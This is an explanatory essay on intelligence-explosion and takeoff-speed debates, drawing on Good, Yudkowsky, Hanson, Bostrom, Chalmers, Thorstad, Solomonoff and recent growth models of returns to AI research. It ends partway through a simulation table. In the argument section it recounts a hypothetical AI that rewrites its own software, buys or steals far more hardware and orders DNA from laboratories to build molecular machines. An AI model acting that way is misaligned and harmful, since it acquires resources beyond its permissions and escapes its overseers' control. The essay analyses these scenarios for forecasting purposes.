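# How fast could a human-level AI become superintelligent by improving itself?

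## The question and its terms

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself again, and so surpass human ability. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing academics by e-mail for a community blog, asked them for the probability that a human-level AI would modify itself up to vastly superhuman ability within hours, within days, and within less than five years. An early version of the question also specified that the AI ran at human speed and had a fast internet connection.

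Estimates of how long a human-level AI would take to become superintelligent by improving itself range from hours to decades, and some researchers think it would not happen at all. Much of this range reflects disagreement about how AI research works, but some of it arises because people define "human-level", "superhuman" and "self-modify" differently.

### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person could, and the machines it designed would be better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence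 far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly depends on this process repeating, with one AI building a second, the second building a third, and each being a better AI researcher than its maker.

Good's argument does not determine how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements could continue forever without their total reaching twice the size of the first. If the improvements are equally large but each takes twice as long to find as the last, ability grows without limit, but soon too slowly to notice. Both cases are consistent with everything Good wrote about machines designing better machines, so estimating the speed also requires facts about how hard each improvement is and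 how long it takes to build.

Good's machine is also more capable at the start, since it already surpasses every person at every intellectual task, whereas Kruel asked about an AI as competent as an ordinary professional. Much of the dispute is about the gap in ability between these two machines.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. He thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he devoted part of the paper to a theory of how assemblies of brain cells could hold meanings and memories. Engineers eventually built capable AI in a different way, which affects what an AI could change in itself.

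### What the words mean

A human-level AI is about as good as skilled people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, though it may be far ahead in one and a little behind in another. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Fitch used a similar working definition, under which a superintelligence thinks far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest".

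Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long that transition takes. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research. A takeoff need not be an explosion, since human researchers could in principle bring AI from human level to superintelligence at a steady rate, without AI contributing to the research.

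Self-modification means that an AI changes its own code, training or weights (the numbers that store a trained model's abilities). An AI can do this once and stop, but recursive self-improvement requires a loop in which each improved AI, or its successor, makes the next improvement.

Writers disagree about how much of that work the AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Ord uses it broadly enough to cover cases where people still do almost everything, cases where AI does everything, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense has been going on for years, but in Anthropic's sense it had not begun when the company wrote.

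### When the clock starts and stops

The start of a takeoff is hard to pinpoint because AI systems reach human level at different skills at different times. Anthropic reported that by mid-2026 its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue. Whether such a system counts as human-level depends on the skill being considered.

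The choice of starting point can greatly change the answer. Suppose an AI overtakes the best programmers in January 2030, matches good researchers at choosing experiments in January 2034, and becomes superintelligent a week later. Two people who agree on all of these events would report a takeoff of about four years if they started the clock at programming, or one week if they started it at research judgement.

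Kruel first asked about "human-level" machine intelligence. After readers complained that the phrase was unclear, he listed the skills he had in mind and added that the AI might have them unevenly. Some of the people he interviewed interpreted the phrase in their own ways. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, took it to mean doing about 80% of human jobs as well as people do them. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, noted that a system might be human-level in the way a child is, in which case we should allow another twenty years for it to mature.

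More fundamentally, the end point is hard to define because intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord distinguishes two problems. The first is that people disagree about what to measure. Some define intelligence as the range of tasks a system can do, and others as how efficiently it learns new ones. The second is that even if people agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would have no rule for saying how far apart two systems are.

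Whether progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have gained Elo points, the standard rating for players, at a roughly steady rate. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a strength *s*, defined so that the odds of player *i* beating player *j* are *s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. So a program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially in strength, by about 78% a year. Both scales are valid. Someone who says that an AI is "twice as intelligent" as a person, or that its progress is "accelerating", has chosen a scale, often without saying so.

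Some scales even reach infinity when nothing remarkable has happened. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a fixed kind of task. Its average time between mistakes can rise without limit, while the share of tasks it gets right rises no higher than 100%. The system might still lack skills that those tasks don't require.

Better thinking is also different from more thinking. If a company finds a way to run a human-level AI on a thousandth of the hardware, it can run a thousand copies where it used to run one. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and many mathematical models of takeoff describe this kind of growth rather than a rise in intelligence itself. A thousand good researchers can do a great deal of work, but whether they count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. Forecasters who count them will give earlier dates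 for superintelligence.

### What an AI would be changing

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numbers called weights. People write a much shorter program that defines the network's structure and a procedure for adjusting the weights, and they gather data, chiefly text and computer code. In a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the data better. Shorter rounds of training follow, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. Engineers then add ordinary software, known as a harness or scaffold, that lets the model use tools and keep notes. Researchers run experiments at every stage, often on smaller models, because they can seldom tell whether a proposed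 change will help by reading its code. Training AI, running it and testing ideas all require computing power, known as compute.

"Modifying itself" could therefore mean several things. An AI could rewrite its own harness, which takes seconds or minutes and leaves the model inside unchanged. It could train its existing weights further, which takes longer and needs suitable data. Or it could redesign the training procedure and start from scratch, which takes a full training run. It could not easily correct its reasoning line by line, because its weights are numbers whose function researchers can so far interpret only in part.

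Self-improvement can mean two rather different things here. Kruel's wording suggests a single running program that rewrites itself, perhaps on one machine and perhaps before anyone notices. AI companies are working towards an organisation in which AIs do the research and each generation of models designs and trains the next. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists among the company's goals "building an automated AI researcher" while finding ways for people to remain part of the loop. In this second case, the "self" that improves is a series of models, and a later model finishes the process that an earlier one began.

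The company route uses the company's chips, data and staff, and it moves only as fast as training runs and experiments allow. The lone program avoids those delays only to the extent that it can improve without training runs and experiments. Ord doubts that it can improve much this way. He thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some gains, but that they would soon run out unless the model inside also changed. A program that obtained enough compute could train its own successor, as a company does, so many estimates of speed depend on whether the AI can get more hardware.

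### Three feedback loops

An AI could contribute more than better software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own development and compare how long one turn of each takes.

In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using a finished model, and these produce an AI that finds further improvements. The main delay is training a new leading model, which is estimated to take about three months. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time.

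In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Better chips give AI more compute, which makes it better at designing chips. Each turn of the loop takes many months because factories must adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of new chips.

The chip production loop is physical. AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories. The chips they produce run more AIs, which design better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

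Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over these kinds of work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff at work and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research depends on specialised knowledge that engineers at other firms pass to one another, and its experiments need physical hardware. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. If the software loop alone can produce accelerating progress on a fixed amount of hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If it can't, software and chip technology together might still produce an intelligence explosion, or all three loops might, more gradually.

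The slow loops may still have much room for improvement. One very rough estimate is that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. Better chip technology could add a further factor of a million, and building more chips with energy captured on Earth could add another factor of a hundred thousand.

Ord divides the loops more finely and calls the time for one turn the generation time. It ranges from seconds for a new scaffold, through months for a better way of training, to decades for a successor to the light-based process that now prints the most advanced chips. Five years, one of Kruel's three periods, would allow about twenty turns of the software loop at three months each, and perhaps one or two turns of the chip production loop. A full training run takes more than a day, so a rise within hours or days would have to come from changes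 that need no such run, or from much faster training. Davidson and his co-authors allow that AI may shorten the delays as it improves, but how much is disputed.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

AI already does much of the work in the software loop. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, though people still chose the goals. The company wrote "We are not there yet" about AI developing its own successor fully autonomously. In September OpenAI said that its AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). By November Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an assessment by the independent evaluator METR (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating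 AI development amid slowdown calls*).

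## Arguments for and against a rise within hours or days

AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, but the gains took months to appear. The case for a rise within days is much older than today's systems and draws on general facts about computers, brains and research. One of its best-known advocates is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. In late 2008 he debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that self-improvement, once it could sustain itself, would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this line as representative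 of the position.

### The case for a very fast rise

The argument usually starts from four premises:

1. A human-level AI is a program, so people or the AI itself can copy it and run it on faster computers.
2. The AI doing the research is also what the research improves, so every gain adds to the ability that looks for the next one.
3. Human intelligence is well below the highest level possible.
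4. Fairly small changes in brains made a large difference to ability during human evolution.

The conclusion is that an AI that reached human level would soon far surpass that level. For this to happen within days, the AI must also be able to go through many rounds of improvement without waiting for anything slow, such as a new chip factory or a training run of several months. Much of the dispute about speed is over whether it could do this.

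Faster computers would shorten each round of improvement. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a version of this idea from the 1980s. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and human-level AIs take over that work. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so they make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The total is four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Even on these assumptions, the first two doublings take three of the four years, and doublings come days apart only near the end. The calculation also includes only the time spent thinking, but builders cannot put up a chip factory faster just because its designers think faster.

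Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. This is a reason to think superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how long an AI would take to reach it.

The argument from evolution is meant to show that intelligence does not become too much harder to increase as it rises. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence required exponentially more work, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Elsewhere he warns against using the growth of early human brains as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra brain tissue adds. He takes that growth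 as evidence that extra tissue was becoming more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. The evolutionary record is therefore evidence about whether large gains are possible without enormous effort. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because natural selection took hundreds of thousands of years to make changes that an engineer might make within hours or might never find.

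Yudkowsky adds that no human invention, including farming, science and computers, has let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how those neurons process information. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents of all three, so he expects its growth to be much faster than any in human history.

He uses the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to explain the difference between growth that sustains itself and growth that is fast. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. Because its growth depended on these late neutrons, the reaction doubled only every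 two minutes. If the neutrons that fission releases immediately had been enough on their own to make *k* 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky says he offers the pile as a simple case to think with, not as an argument by analogy. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories. He imagines such an AI rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, so even in this scenario a single order could take three days. It then builds molecular machines from the results and uses them to make faster processors.

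### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

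At first, people do most of the work of improving the system. As it improves, it may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. If effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, while the effort needed for each further gain stays constant, growth is exponential. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but as an illustration, a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. To complete them in three days, the system would have to double its intelligence about every seven hours. In a two-year takeoff it would double about every ten weeks, and in a thirty-year takeoff about every three years.

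Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In an example from Bostrom, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, and the system's capacity was doubling every 18 months before the system contributed much to its own design. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the first doubling of intelligence in this model takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and by the end of month 18 its intelligence has no upper limit.

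We can reproduce these figures by supposing that people keep working at a constant rate and that the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, starting level with them. With *I* = 1 at that starting point, the time needed to reach intelligence *I* is

*t* = 18 × log₂(2*I* / (1 + *I*)) months

As *I* grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2, its logarithm approaches 1 and *t* approaches 18 months. So the entire climb takes as long as one doubling took before the system began to help. Feedback accelerates the climb, but its length still depends on the starting rate. For the climb to take three days, people would already have to be doubling the system's intelligence every three days without its help, about 180 times as fast as in Bostrom's example.

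Bostrom had several reasons to expect that AI would be easy to improve around human level. A project could buy much more hardware. A system that could read at machine speed could absorb the internet. Researchers might be missing only one insight. He also expected a human-level AI to attract more money and staff, which would increase the effort to improve it even before the AI was doing most of that work itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

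A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a project would reach human level without having already used resources such as the internet. If reading the internet helps and a machine can do it quickly, developers will have the machine do it before it reaches human level. Today's models developed this way, training on vast amounts of text before they could do any research. Another commenter replies that some resources may be useless to a system until it reaches a certain level. A human-level AI might also earn or steal money for more hardware, although this would help a small group more than a project with a government's budget.

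### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson objected that when tools help to improve one another, the burst of improvement usually runs out quickly. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that each help to improve the others, keeps the improved tools to itself, and goes on improving them until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, he noted, but he counted no more than three such bursts in all of human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

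Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared work over a network. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century early, and its tools were unusually good at improving one another. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team scattered. As far as Hanson could tell, their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He thought that seeing modern software would not have helped them much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

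If AI improves in the same way, no single system can pull far ahead of an economy full of people and other machines. Yudkowsky attributes a version of this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this version, the first human-level AIs would be expensive and would do a small share of the world's mental work. As they became cheaper, that share would grow, and economic growth would gradually speed up until the world economy, which now takes decades to double, doubled in between a month and a year. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore partly about whether one project or the whole economy would take off, since the economy could grow very fast even if any one AI improved slowly.

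Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. In the comments to the debate, he said that human brains took over the world partly because of "recursivity", which Engelbart's team lacked. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its structure. The team had better software each year but used it with the same brains. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and saw no reason why AIs should accumulate advantages more easily than teams of people with tools.

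Arithmetic in *Superintelligence 6* helps explain why Engelbart's loop may have been weak. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, which speeds up Google's next improvement by only about 0.05%. Improving a tool noticeably speeds up the next improvement only if the tool affects most of the work. A human-level AI could do nearly all the thinking that goes into AI research, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence against a fast rise. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss. If progress in AI comes from thousands of small improvements, and each needs testing, even a brilliant AI could still have a lot of testing to do.

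Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull ahead, including that its design depends on a few crucial choices and that rivals cannot easily copy it. He argued that farming and industry had created less extreme winners than earlier transitions because information leaked more easily between competitors. Leaks would narrow one AI company's lead over another, but they would not necessarily slow the whole field, because a discovery that spreads can speed up everyone's research.

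### Whether better AIs design still better ones

Chalmers tried to state Good's argument carefully enough that critics would have to say which step they rejected. He used three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI could get from the first level to the second because whatever method produces a human-level AI can probably be extended. Programmers improve nearly every program after its first version. Copying a human brain into a computer would be an exception, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

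The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the idea that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its ability to design other intelligent systems rises in proportion. Under this thesis, an AI 10% more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10% more intelligent again, and the gains compound. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no AI in the series is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

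In support of the thesis, Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to invent the computer. Chalmers thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that large returns would persist through many generations of AI. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

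Chalmers had partly anticipated the second objection. He said his argument also works for any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, as long as other important abilities tend to rise with it. But Thorstad replies that the example fails on this reading too, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any ability to design things, or that the gap between Turing and other people was small.

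In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that a teacher offered him. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, who would teach still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suspected that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. Someone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible answer is that a designer can change the machine's structure, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

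In the same article, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his original paper. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on proportionality, which he thought his case might largely depend on. His fallback argument was that even if AIs could become only slightly more intelligent than people, hundreds of them running very fast might do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. That would be close to superintelligence in its effects, but it would require enormous amounts of hardware and work that didn't have to stop for experiments.

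Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable, and mentioned days only as a view some people held about the final step.

### Whether good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence because it requires rapid growth to continue through several factors of ten. He cites world population as a warning. Its growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, but growth later slowed. However, how strong the evidence must be depends on how unlikely the hypothesis seemed at the outset, and people who find Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution convincing will consider it less unlikely than Thorstad does.

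Thorstad's more specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors per chip kept doubling because companies put far more people and money into the work.

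The chip figures also undermine Bostrom's example, which implied falling recalcitrance because it assumed that a system could double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the historical doublings Bostrom cited needed rapidly increasing effort, so recalcitrance had been rising. He concludes that Bostrom's model, once corrected, would not even produce exponential growth.

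AI researchers could hold more knowledge than any person, which would remove one reason why human research slows. But Thorstad argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. This seems right, but growth in research effort can compensate. Transistor counts kept doubling for decades while ideas became harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough. AI labour could grow much faster than any human workforce, but neither side of the philosophical debate supplied the numbers needed to tell whether the extra labour would outweigh the extra difficulty.

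Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. Compute used for chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding has grown exponentially, while performance has improved roughly linearly. However, the chess and Go results depend on the scale, because a steady rise in Elo rating is exponential growth in strength. Chalmers, who defends the argument for an explosion, similarly concedes that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps logarithmic, measure.

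Bottlenecks are the most direct objection to a rise within hours or days. Thorstad notes that if AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the process becomes at most ten times faster. A three-month development cycle would still take about nine days, and an AI that needed ten such cycles to become superintelligent would take about three months.

An AI with excellent judgement would waste fewer experiments, but each experiment would still take time. Luuk simulated researchers who differed in how often they chose the most promising hypothesis, with every test taking a fixed time. Even a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster. Because the simulation assumes the fixed test time, it illustrates the consequences of a bottleneck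 but cannot show that one exists. Luuk acknowledges that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most research on AI software.

### Which disputed premises are empirical

Several of these disputes are about facts researchers can measure. They can examine how much research effort each doubling in AI software efficiency has required, and whether that amount is rising. They can check whether past progress came from a few large insights or many small ones, and how quickly rival companies reproduced them. They can also measure how much of AI research an AI can do, how many copies the available hardware can run, and how long the remaining training runs and experiments take. Researchers can also partly test proportionality by checking whether models that score higher are better at improving other models, although they can't yet do this for models far beyond human ability.

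Evidence cannot settle which scale of intelligence to use or what starting point to time the rise from. Reasoning about minds in general also cannot determine whether one round of improvement takes a minute or three months. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it would be to improve a general AI, and he hoped only to establish whether self-improvement would take off at all. Some more recent advocates of an intelligence explosion argue for a longer period. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

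## Growth models: how returns to research set the pace

Research gets harder as it advances, and AI labour can keep ahead of that difficulty only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs. Growth models quantify this comparison. They show how long a takeoff would last under given assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but researchers still have to supply the input values.

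### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) contains one of the first sets of equations for this loop. In his model, AI improves itself by lowering the price of hardware. The cost of computing was halving about every four years through the work of a computer science community that he estimated at several thousand creative people at most. He reasoned that if machines of equal ability doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years.

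Let *c* be the size of the community, counting people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let *R* be yearly spending on AI researchers, where *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to the amount spent times the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Setting *A* to 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when *c* is 1. Because more researchers make computing cheaper and cheaper computing buys more researchers, *c* reaches infinity on a finite date for any positive *R*. This takes about four and a half years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21 and a half years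 if it is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million dollars forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point corresponds to *R* = 0.1, so the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later. Before those 11 years, he also allowed roughly ten years to get from the first human-level machine to the ten thousand needed to match the community, so his takeoff lasts about two decades.

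He did not expect a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped applying. The cost of computing had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he had no more than "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

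A more basic weakness of the second equation is that it lets a community of fixed size halve the cost of computing every four years forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. The falling productivity of research on computer chips contradicts this. Later models add a term for rising difficulty.

### Returns to research

Many recent models also leave out new hardware and consider only the gains from better software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs.

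Progress can accelerate even as research gets harder, but only if each doubling of the AI workforce takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Suppose each AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes a single AI two papers, or two months. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second and four AIs need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, or a month and a half, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

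Returns to research, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *S* is the level of software and *C* is all the research done so far, and both equal 1 at the start, then

*S* = *C*^*r*

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *C* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, their effective number is proportional to *S*, and twice as many are available for each new doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

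2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, only if *r* is above 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took one month.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
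| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |

The starting figure of one month comes from a rough guess by Eth and Davidson, who estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months and thought that fully automated research might shorten this to a month or two. Even when *r* is 0.7 and progress is slowing, the first five doublings take only about ten months and improve software roughly thirtyfold. The remaining five take more than three and a half years.

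For all ten doublings to fit into one day at *r* = 1.2, the first would have to take less than four hours. A higher *r* helps little. As *r* rises, each doubling comes closer to taking half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of AIs that speed up computers, so ten doublings always take at least about twice as long as the first. A thousandfold gain within a day therefore needs a first doubling of about 12 hours or less, even if ideas never get harder to find. Starting from one doubling every six months, software research would have to become at least 365 times as fast as soon as AI took it over, and more than a thousand times as fast if *r* were 1.2. In this model, a rise within a day depends mainly on how fast research is moving at the start.

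The formula assumes that software can improve forever, despite physical limits, and that every discovery immediately improves all the AIs doing the research. Both assumptions make takeoff look faster than it would be. The formula also holds hardware fixed, which makes takeoff look slower, since companies would probably keep adding chips. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain in software would be enough to turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence.

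### How researchers have estimated *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work, because the same definition applies to research by people. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially, *r* is approximately the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, the typical computer algorithm has become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a crude measure of effort, grew by about 7% a year. These rates give an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

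They give more weight to a study of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true.

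Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two kinds of gains that these figures miss. Engineers improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. New software also gives models new abilities, as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones. Each adjustment might double *r*, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

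The historical data have several weaknesses for this purpose:

- A count of researchers ignores changes in their skill and in the equipment they use.
- The image-recognition study measures the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the cost of using one.
- Compute grew throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments.
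- Each increase in compute let researchers look for easy discoveries at a scale nobody had tried before, which they could not keep doing on fixed hardware.

The equation *S* = *C*^*r* is an assumption. Eth and Davidson support it with evidence from other technologies, such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But they also list it as one possible mistake that could overturn their analysis.

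A range of 0.5 to 2 allows almost any answer. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take 3.3 months at 2 and 85 years at 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden dealt with this uncertainty by running a simulation many times with different inputs. Each run begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

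| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

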